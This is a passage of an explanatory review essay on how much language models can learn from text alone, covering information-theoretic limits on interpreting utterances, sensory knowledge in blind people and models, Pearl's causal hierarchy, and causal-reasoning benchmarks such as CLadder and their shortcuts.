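H(M|U,C) is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small, because people generally understand each other. I(M;C|U) is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the utterance, and a reader who sees only the utterance lacks it.

The next step is to turn uncertainty into a limit on how often a reader can be right. Suppose there are K possible meanings and the reader guesses correctly with probability p. If we know the guess, we still need to find out whether it was right, which takes H₂(p) bits on average, where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). When it was wrong, we also need to find out which of the other K−1 meanings was intended, which takes at most log₂(K−1) bits. The total can't be less than the uncertainty we started with, so

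p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(K−1)

This is a version of a standard result called Fano's inequality. It applies to any representation a model computes from the utterance, because computation can't add information about the speaker that the utterance didn't contain.

If there are nine possible meanings and one bit of uncertainty remains, the reader's chance of being right can be no higher than the largest p for which H₂(p) + 3(1−p) is at least 1, where the 3 is log₂ 8. At p = 0.86 the two terms are about 0.58 and 0.42, so the ceiling is about 0.86. This is the best result that any pattern of one-bit uncertainty would allow, and the reader may do much worse. Suppose an interviewer says "Interesting", and half the time she means that the answer was good and half the time that it was odd. That is also one bit of uncertainty, but nobody who sees only the word can be right more than half the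 time.

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the bound on artificial languages. In some of these, a symbol meant nothing without the context that served as its key. Small networks trained to guess meanings from symbols stayed below the bound, as they had to. The experiments on natural language are more interesting but harder to interpret.

### Dropped pronouns and colour names

Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener will know who they mean, so "do you have chewing gum?" needs no word for "you". Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 lines from Chinese television subtitles, each with one pronoun that was either present or dropped, and found that speakers had dropped it in 20.3% of them. They ran a sample of 50,000 lines through six models, three language models and three that also handle images, and trained a small network to guess from each model's activations which of 12 pronouns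 was the right one.

A simple baseline reads off the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I". It scored 0.85, getting only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns right, and none of the six models did much better. The paper gives the theoretical ceiling as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another. At either figure, a perfect reader would get roughly two thirds of the dropped pronouns right.

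A reader who used the whole line might beat that ceiling of 0.94. To calculate it, Cheng and Cotterell sorted the lines into only 13 forms, one for each pronoun and one for none, and ignored all the other words. Yet those words can help, since a question about chewing gum is more likely to concern "you" than "I", even when the pronoun is missing. The models' failure to get far past the baseline is better evidence than the ceiling that single subtitles contain little information about dropped pronouns, but the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell accept that leading models might do better.

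The colour experiment used a game in which two players see the same three colour chips and one describes a target chip, for example as "Darkish red", so that the other can pick it. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They then tested how closely a network could recover the target colour from a model's activations for the description, without being given the three chips. They placed the colours in a cube with sides of length 1, where the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people, and counted a guess as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the target. The ceiling on accuracy was 0.70, and all six models scored below it.

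This ceiling is less secure than the one for separate meanings. To handle a continuous range, Cheng and Cotterell choose a tolerance ε and place as many markers as they can at least 2ε apart. They assign each meaning to its nearest marker, then apply the bound for separate meanings to identifying that marker. Their proof assumes that a guess within ε of the meaning always has the same nearest marker, but if the meaning is near the border between two markers, the guess may be closer to the other one.

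The bound for continuous meanings doesn't hold as stated, so 0.70 is not a proven limit for colours. Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 16, with a tolerance of 1 and nine markers at 0, 2, 4 and so on. A speaker always means either 0.9 or 1.1, equally often, and the words don't show which. The nearest marker is 0 in one case and 2 in the other, so one bit of uncertainty remains and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.86. But a reader who always guesses 1 is only ever off by 0.1, so every guess is within the tolerance.

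The researchers also had to estimate the remaining uncertainty with a classifier that used the models' own features, because people described the colours in too many different ways to count each description. If the classifier missed something in the words, the estimated ceiling would be too low. It is still plausible that a phrase like "darkish red" covers a range of colours and that no reader could say exactly which one the speaker saw.

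### From one line to a whole document

The bound for separate meanings is sound, but it applies to a reader who sees one utterance and nothing else. Language models usually read much more than that. If W is the part of the context that somebody wrote down, the uncertainty that remains is

H(M|U,W) = H(M|U) − I(M;W|U)

and the ceiling rises with everything useful in W. A full script shows who is talking to whom, which may be all a reader needs to supply a missing "you". If the interviewer's "Interesting" comes from a transcript, the next line may be "Could you tell us more?" or "Let's move on." Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to future work.

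Their limit also has little to do with how a reader learned the language. A native Mandarin speaker who saw one subtitle without the picture would face the same limit as a model, and so would a model trained on films. The three models that could handle images had no advantage in the experiment, where they too received only the words. A reader can fail to work out what one interviewer meant by "Interesting" and still learn, from thousands of transcripts where the meaning is clear, that the word has both uses and how common each one is. Cheng and Cotterell's argument that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn" treats interpreting a single remark and learning how a word is used as one task.

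Some of the context is never written down, such as the interviewer's tone of voice or a glance at her colleague. The perfect reader can still recover what she meant if it affected later writing, such as her notes or the letter offering the job. Otherwise, the reader can at best assign each possible meaning its correct probability.

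## Knowledge of the senses and the body

Text should be the weakest source of knowledge about what things look like, how they feel to the touch and how the body moves. Writers mostly leave these things out, and words can describe a texture or a shade of brown only roughly. People blind from birth offer something close to a natural experiment, because they learn about appearance largely through language. John Locke thought in the seventeenth century that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might take yellow to be a texture.

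### Animals that people have never seen

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' shares. They also measured how easy each feature is to put into words, using an index that rises when sighted people describe their piles in few words and use the same words as each other.

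| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants agreed with sighted participants least about colour, which is where they should have agreed most if blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions. Sighted participants grouped the polar bear, the sheep and the swan together as white animals, but the blind group's sorting showed no such colour groups.

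Blind people's answers suggest that they inferred what animals look like from what kind of animal they are. Ninety per cent said that pigeons have feathers, but half said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Just over half correctly said that sharks have scales, as fish do. Sharks' scales are too fine to see easily, and most sighted people said that sharks have skin. When Kim and colleagues asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people picked the parrot, while most blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

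Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. These inferences work for broad categories but tend to fail within them. Blind and sighted people both judged elephants to be larger than cows, but only sighted people consistently judged bears to be larger than cows. Colour is hard to infer this way because animals as different as a bird, a bear and a farm animal can all be white.

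A feature can be easy to describe and still go unmentioned, like the whiteness of sheep, and this weakens the case against learning from descriptions. Kim and colleagues considered this explanation and knew of no evidence for it, but it is what reporting bias would predict. Blind people also know from touch what "round" means, but have no such experience of "white". They are therefore not text-only learners, and touch may partly explain their success with shape.

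### Association or inference

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan proposed a simpler explanation later in 2019. They reanalysed the animal judgments using word statistics and argued that these statistics could be a source of visual knowledge. A learner might treat crows and pigeons as similar in shape because the two words appear in similar contexts, without reasoning about birds. Kim and colleagues replied that even a program learning from text would do better if it made inferences, for instance from an animal's kind to its shape, or from the fur of lions to the fur of bears.

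The two sides are partly answering different questions. If word statistics predict people's judgments, the information is in the language. But those statistics also reflect which animals are birds, so the predictions can't show whether blind people used the word associations directly or reasoned from the animal's category.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and colour helped only one object in each pair to do its job. Both groups estimated that this object would have more colours. The blind group's estimates correlated at 0.82 with other people's ratings of how useful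 colours would be to each object. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

People can be wrong about what influenced them, but the correlation with other people's ratings doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. The correlation is evidence for inference, though word association could produce some of the pattern, since "colourful" probably occurs more often near "fairy tale" than near "manual".

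GPT-4 also gave more colours to the objects that needed them, and its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted individuals. The difference between its estimates within each pair correlated with the blind group's (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted group's (0.23). GPT-4 explained one answer by referring to the manuals it had "seen". Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it used a causal model of colour or a very large memory.

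Memory gives models one clear advantage over blind people. Only half of the blind participants in earlier work called bananas yellow and polar bears white, whereas GPT-4 can report that aardvarks are brown and axolotls pink. A person may forget an arbitrary fact heard once or twice, but a model trained on trillions of tokens can retain it. Blind people's knowledge of colour is therefore a poor guide to how much text can teach.

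### Ratings of 4,442 words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison, using two sets of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as pleasantness, excitement and size. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts. The two sets share 4,442 words.

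The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. The models responded that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" would experience a flower by smelling it, or by moving their torso.

They then tested, for each model and scale, whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no sign that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six of these results on the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

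Xu and colleagues also used a second method, which compared how the words related to one another. If a word's six sensory ratings are treated as coordinates, "pasta" should lie closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. They measured the distance between every pair of words, once with a model's ratings and once with a person's, and correlated the two sets of distances. For the OpenAI models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory scales, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement, with no clear difference between the two. So the paper's main finding, that models match people steadily less well from non-sensory to sensory to motor features, doesn't hold equally for every model and measure.

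Movement may be hard to learn from text because writers describe it less, or because people know it mainly by doing it. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to say how. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

Xu and colleagues also compared models they classed as trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini, with the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The gains were largest on scales that go with vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to picture, as we would expect if images helped. The strength of a scale's link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

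This doesn't show that images were necessary. GPT-4 was a stronger model in other ways, and Hauptman and colleagues classed the version they tested as text-only. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. If better training on text can produce the same result, some of the gain they attribute to images may have another cause.

A model may also score low because it fails to use what it has learned. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight were almost uncorrelated with people's own ratings (−0.08). After further training on human ratings of 2,358 words, its correlations on a separate set of words rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven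 scales. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved its ratings of movement for English words.

A few thousand ratings don't show how every other word relates to touch or hearing, so the model must already have had much of that information. But training on the same kind of material as questions and answers did little to improve its ratings. The model seems to have learned partly how people use a rating scale, so a model that uses the scale badly may have more information about the senses than its ratings suggest.

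### Asking a text-only model to imagine seeing

Bringing this knowledge out may not require further training. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) studied Qwen3, a family of models trained only on text. They gave the models captions of 1,024 images from Wikipedia and asked them to imagine seeing each scene, to imagine hearing it, or simply to continue. The models wrote 128 tokens each time, and the researchers averaged the models' internal activations over those tokens. They then compared these averages with the activations of a vision model, trained only on images, that was given the actual pictures.

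The two models' activations aren't directly comparable, so the comparison relies on neighbours. For each item i, let N(i) be the k items closest to it in the language model, and N′(i) the k items closest to it in the vision model. With n items, the alignment between the models is

A = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the two lists share three items on average, the alignment is 0.3.

The cue to see raised alignment with the vision model and lowered alignment with a model trained on sounds. The cue to hear had the opposite effect. For example, given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without a cue, Qwen3 wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, it described fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the neighbours became other plates of food.

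Wang and colleagues checked that visual vocabulary alone didn't explain the result. Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered the alignment, and so did removing the sensory words from the model's text. The details had to suit the scene, and Qwen3 could only have learned them from text.

The cues had no such benefit when the model merely read the caption. Qwen3 had to write a description of what the scene would look like before its activations resembled those of a model given the image. When a Qwen3 model answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing them raised its accuracy only from 64.8% to 67.1%. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and imagining a plausible scene doesn't reveal whether the actual picture contains a particular object, such as a dog.

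### What comes to mind unprompted

Larger and newer models show a similar gap between what they can report and what they bring up. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models abstract words such as "justice" and asked what properties or situations came to mind. They sorted the answers into bodily and sensory experience, feelings and other inner states, social content, and word associations. For "justice", "law" would be a word association, and the anger of someone who has been cheated would be an inner state.

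Models gave more word associations and fewer inner states than people did. The frequency of each kind of answer for each word correlated at no more than 0.37 between any model and people, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. For a second set of words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better, and the models agreed with one another much more than with people.

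The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, touch and morality. The best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones. In two small Google models, the researchers found features whose activity tracked many of these scales. Forcing a feature to a high value made one of the models list more properties of the matching kind. In the terms used earlier, these models predict and represent much of how people connect words with experience, but make little use of it when they answer freely.

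The figures for people are averages over groups, so a single person wouldn't reach 0.97. The first set of words also came from a study of German speakers and had to be translated for the models. Neither point explains a gap this large, but post-training might explain part of it. An assistant trained to give informative answers may answer "What comes to mind?" with a definition. The leading models in the study were also trained on images, so their answers don't isolate the effect of learning from text.

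Some blind people show a milder version of the same gap. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which some blind participants knew that bananas are yellow but gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging the similarity of objects. A person can know a fact about an object's appearance without ordinarily using it to think about the object.

### Models that can see

Models trained on images as well as text still make simple mistakes, which suggests that text is not the only obstacle. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, in words or with pictures, that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and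 close variants of a question.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with it than with text and symbols. The 73% figure partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, since each group of variants started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy.

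These models' errors show that training on images isn't enough for reliable sight. The errors don't measure what text leaves out, because the models didn't learn from text alone. More reasoning may help so little because it can't restore a detail the model missed in the picture. Any of these models could explain why hot coffee steams, but that knowledge doesn't help it count the four mugs that aren't steaming.

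## Cause and effect

Text should be a better source on causes than on colours, because writers seldom mention that a sheep is white but often explain why things happen, whether in repair manuals, medical journals or accounts of family quarrels. Yet according to a well-known argument, a system that only finds patterns in data can't learn what causes what, however much data it has.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

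The argument comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels. Suppose half of a company's interview candidates wear suits and half wear jeans. The company makes offers to 60% of those in suits and 30% of those in jeans.

The first level is association, or what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. If 60% of candidates who wear suits get offers, then P(offer | suit) = 0.6. The second is intervention, or what would happen if somebody changed something. If a careers adviser put every candidate in a suit, what share would get offers? Pearl writes this as P(offer | do(suit)), where "do" means that somebody set the clothing instead of just observing it. The third is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. If a candidate wore jeans and was turned down, would she have got the job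 in a suit?

The company's figures aren't enough to answer the adviser's question. Suits may impress the panel, in which case putting every candidate in one would raise the offer rate to 60%. But suppose instead that preparation makes a difference and clothes don't. Half of the candidates prepare, and of these, 80% wear a suit and 70% get an offer whatever they wear. Of the unprepared, 20% wear a suit and 20% get an offer, again whatever they wear. The success rate in suits is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and in jeans it is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. These rates match the company's figures, but in this case putting everyone in suits would leave the overall offer rate unchanged at 45%.

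Watching a million more interviews wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same figures. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) give a similar example from school. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but a struggling student would be unwise to do less homework. They argue that we need either expert knowledge of the subject or a different kind of data, such as experimental results, to rule out such mistakes.

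The company could run an experiment by handing out suits and jeans at random. Suppose it still makes offers to 60% of candidates in suits and 30% of those in jeans. We then know that suits help on average, but not whether the rejected candidate in jeans would have succeeded in a suit. If a suit never hurts, 30% of candidates would succeed in either outfit, 30% only in a suit and 40% in neither. Then 30 of every 70 candidates who fail in jeans would have succeeded in a suit, so her chance was 43%. But if some panels dislike suits, perhaps 60% of candidates would succeed only in a suit, 30% only in jeans and 10% in neither. The experiment would give the same results, but her chance would have been 60 in 70, or 86%. As Pearl (2018) points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, we can't repeat the experiment on the same person without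 the treatment.

These examples aren't freaks. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for almost every system of causes, data from one level leave questions at the higher levels open. Some causal knowledge can close the gap. If we know that preparation is the only thing that affects both clothes and offers, we can record who prepared, look at each group separately and weight the results by the size of the group:

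P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is the clothing, y is the offer and z is whether the candidate prepared. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 for suits and the same for jeans, so wearing a suit doesn't affect the chance of an offer. But to rely on this result, we must already know that preparation is the only thing to adjust for, because we can't learn that from the figures.

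### What readers learn that watchers don't

Pearl concluded in 2018 that machine learning was stuck at the first level. He argued that a system that only fits the data it observes won't get any higher by refining what it optimises. Language models do learn by fitting data, but their data are people's writing rather than a record of interviews, and people write about all three levels. One writer reports an experiment with randomly assigned clothes, another explains in a careers column that preparation matters more than suits, and a third regrets having worn jeans.

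Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the data in a scientific paper don't become mere observations because we read the paper instead of writing it. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) are far more sceptical about language models in *Causal Parrots*, but they describe the same "loop hole" in the theorem. Observations can't settle causal questions without causal assumptions, but when the observations are text, they may include those assumptions. Someone who wants to know how altitude affects temperature could take readings on many mountains and fit a causal model to them, or look up the answer in an encyclopedia.

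Much of what people write about their own actions is less useful for learning cause and effect. Someone who posts "I wore a suit and got the job" chose the suit herself, and may also have prepared for the interview. A million such posts would mix up the effects of clothes and preparation, just as the company's figures do. Text helps because some writers have separated these effects, by experiment or by argument, and reported what they found, though a model also learns from writers who got it wrong.

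### Learning to experiment from a record

A model may be able to learn the results of experiments from text without learning how to find out anything new. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a neural network could also learn how to experiment. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links between them in every round. The network had five turns to set variables and see what changed, and then had to make one named variable as large as possible. It was trained only to imitate the recorded moves of an expert program, without trying anything itself during training.

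In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, D was the best variable to change to raise E. The network discovered this through its own experiments and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the best strategy more often than simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever setting had produced the highest value. In a second version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to test only those five, even in combinations that weren't in the recordings.

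Explanations could also make up for a missing experiment. In another game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and a hidden rule determined which of these features earned a reward. In one set of recordings, the winning object stood out in all three ways, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape. When different objects later stood out in different ways, these networks chose the one with the unusual shape, while networks that had learned explanations about texture chose the one with the unusual texture.

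Lampinen and colleagues then put a version of this game into words for Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text. They showed it four examples of experiments in which the hidden rule involved only two of the features, then tested it on a rule involving the third. Chinchilla could work out the new rule only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. But the researchers had selected examples that worked well for the first two features, and Chinchilla chose from only a short list of experiments.

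These results are consistent with the theorem. The recordings included interventions and their outcomes, but the networks still had to intervene at test time because watching wasn't enough to reveal the new links. Pearl's argument applies to a system that has only seen the company's figures. It is much weaker for a system that has read how other people ran experiments and can run its own, as a model with software tools often can.

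### Stated facts and new cases

Most causal questions people ask a chatbot don't need an experiment, because somebody has already written down the answer. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) searched the published training text of OLMo, a small open model, and found "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across the two text collections they searched, exact statements of correct causal relations outnumbered incorrect ones 12 to 1 on average.

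OLMo tended to be more accurate about causes that its training text stated more often. To test whether repetition itself caused this, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between things with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke", and trained the model further on documents that stated each one up to 1,000 times. Accuracy rose with the number of statements. Reporting bias therefore affects causal knowledge too, since a model may be less accurate about ordinary causes that people rarely mention.

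Facts stated in text help to explain an early success. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the names of variables and asked which caused which. According to Feng and colleagues, the models beat the best statistical methods on several datasets. Those methods work from numerical data, but a model that has read that mountains are cold doesn't need temperature data. GPT-4 had probably also seen some of the test, because when the researchers showed it part of one data table, it could fill in 61% of the rest.

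The same year, Zečević and colleagues conjectured that language models answer causal questions correctly only when their training data contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to predict the text. They called such models "causal parrots". They admitted that proving this was probably infeasible, since it would mean tracing the causal facts to their source in the training data, so they tested how well the models of the time answered causal questions.

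Some of their own results fit the conjecture badly. In one small test, they described causal chains between invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and asked what followed. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 can't have recalled from its training text that Quabs cause Wahrgs. It may have learned the general pattern that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, but applying such a pattern to a new case is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

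*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can work out cause and effect or only recall it. The questions were based on news from 2024, which was too recent to be in the models' training data. All four models did worse than on older tests, and Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the harder questions. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly relying on recall. However, the new questions may have been more difficult, and all four models are now old.

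### One effect with two possible causes

We can keep a reasoner from relying on stored facts by giving it the causal rules and asking about a new case. A common choice is a collider, a structure in which two independent causes lead to the same effect. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are well qualified and, independently, half know somebody who works there. Each of these causes an offer with probability 0.8. A background rate of 0.1 covers all other causes of an offer, such as a shortage of applicants.

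The effect fails to happen only if every cause fails. Write C₁ and C₂ for the two causes, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, m for their strength and b for the background rate. The probability of the effect is

P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)^C₁ (1 − m)^C₂

An applicant with neither advantage gets an offer with probability 0.1. With one advantage, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82, and with both it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964.

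Suppose the firm has 4,000 applicants, 1,000 for each combination of qualification and contact. It makes 964 offers to those who are qualified and have a contact, 820 to those who are only qualified, 820 to those who only have a contact and 100 to those with neither. If we know only that someone got an offer, the chance that she is qualified is 1,784 in 2,704, or 0.66. If we then learn that she has a contact, the chance falls to 964 in 1,784, or 0.54. If we instead learn that she has none, it rises to 820 in 920, or 0.89.

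Knowing someone at the firm doesn't make anybody less qualified, and among the applicants as a whole the two are unrelated. The contact lowers our estimate because it already accounts for the offer, an effect known as explaining away. Psychologists can measure it by the gap between the last two figures, which is 0.35 here. The size of the gap depends heavily on the background rate:

| Background rate | Chance she is qualified, if she has no contact | If we don't know | If she has a contact | Gap |
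|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

If offers often come about for other reasons, an offer to someone without a contact tells us much less about her qualifications.

### How students and models explain away

In a study published in 2017, psychologists gave problems like this to 48 students at New York University. One problem described societies in which city living and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility, and the students rated how likely one fact was given others. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) put the same questions to four language models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did the opposite, judging one cause more likely when the other was present.

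In a larger comparison a year later, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models on the problems (*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*). The students' gap was only about 0.1, and most models showed a much larger one. Most models also treated the causes as independent, as the problem did, but the students tended to think one cause more likely when the other was present, even if they knew nothing about the effect.

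Systems that learned largely from human writing mostly avoided two common human errors. They may have learned to avoid them from people who write about probability, or from later training on checked answers. A model that reasons well about causes may poorly predict what people will conclude, so matching people's answers is the wrong standard for success in causal reasoning.

The students' answers may also have been more sensible than they look. The problems gave no base rates or causal strengths, so no single number was correct. Dettki and colleagues fitted the formula above to each reasoner's answers and found that the students allowed more for unmentioned causes than most models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the stated causes as almost sufficient, with hardly any background rate. With a background rate of 0.5, a perfect reasoner's gap would be 0.12 (see the table), close to the students'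 figure. This can't be the whole explanation, because a high background rate wouldn't lead anyone to treat two independent causes as linked.

The instructions didn't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, so the models weren't wrong to ignore them. But hiring decisions have many causes that nobody lists, and a reasoner that ignores them will be too sure that a successful applicant without a contact is qualified. Taking stated rules this literally could cause problems in moral judgement too.

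Dettki and colleagues also replaced the causes and effects with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" and added irrelevant sentences to the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed. The changes affected weaker models more, though many became steadier when they reasoned step by step. No training text can have stated what u8jzPde0Ig causes, so the stronger models must have applied the rules they were given. But the experiment covers only this one causal structure, and the students never saw the versions with random strings or added sentences.

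### A causal test with shortcuts

CLadder, a much broader benchmark from 2023, uses a program to generate yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a set of causal links, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment would increase the chance of recovery. Because the program can always produce new questions, memorising old ones shouldn't help. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% when it answered directly and 94.7% when it reasoned first.

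Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They gave it the answer to each training question but only surface features of the question itself, such as its length, whether it contained the word "increase" and whether the first probability was larger than the second. The forest scored 87% on other questions from the same generator.

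It could do this because the generated questions contain clues to their answers. Many questions about interventions can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities, even when the text supplies seven. This shortcut is like comparing 60% with 30% in the suit example and concluding that suits help, which would be wrong if preparation explained the difference. In CLadder, the shortcut almost always gives the right answer. In another group, the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not", and the forest got all of them right.

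Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a formal solution requires. Removing the background conditions, the description of the causal links, or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Tiny edits sometimes had much larger effects. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong almost every time after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

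A high score on CLadder is therefore poor evidence that a model can do formal causal inference. Clarke and colleagues also argue that the leading models have probably trained on published CLadder questions and learned the shortcuts. This is plausible because copies of the questions are all over the internet, but they can't confirm it without access to the training data. The forest's 87% doesn't confirm it either, because the forest was trained on thousands of labelled questions and nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 was trained on any.

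Recall of causal facts could also explain the deletion results. If a question about smoking and lung disease leaves out the causal links, a model can supply them from what it has read, and it may guess the direction of an effect without any numbers. It could do this without having seen the benchmark, but it wouldn't be making the inference CLadder was meant to test.

The language models' scores across question types don't look much like what the forest's shortcuts would produce. On counterfactual questions with fixed rules and no chance involved, the forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% when it reasoned first. On questions whose wording alone determines the answer, the forest scored 100%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, scored only 69.7% even with reasoning. A model that had learned the generator's habits should have scored highest on those questions. This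 evidence isn't decisive, because a language model may pick up clues that the forest's short list of features misses. Four small open models scored above 94% overall after training on 16,000 labelled questions.

Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning. Every commercial model they tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 50%, while the forest they had trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. They take this as evidence that the models' skill doesn't carry over to a new test. But it would be odd for several generations of models to improve so much elsewhere and not at all here, so the test itself, or the instruction to answer in one word, may partly explain the scores.

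Clarke and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, keeping both the generator and its questions private. The questions would also need to include more cases like the suits, where comparing two percentages gives the wrong answer.

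## Learning to reason from written reasoning

A model that answers a causal question correctly may be repeating a fact, exploiting a shortcut or following a method. The answer alone doesn't show which, but the training documents that influenced it might. Suppose a model says that (7 − 4) × 7 is 21. The most influential documents should contain that calculation if the model is recalling the answer, but may work through different ones if it has learned how to do arithmetic.

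### Tracing an answer to its documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ran this test on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 questions that needed simple mathematics and 40 that needed a fact, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain.

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it from the training data, train the model again and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the result with an influence function:

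I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

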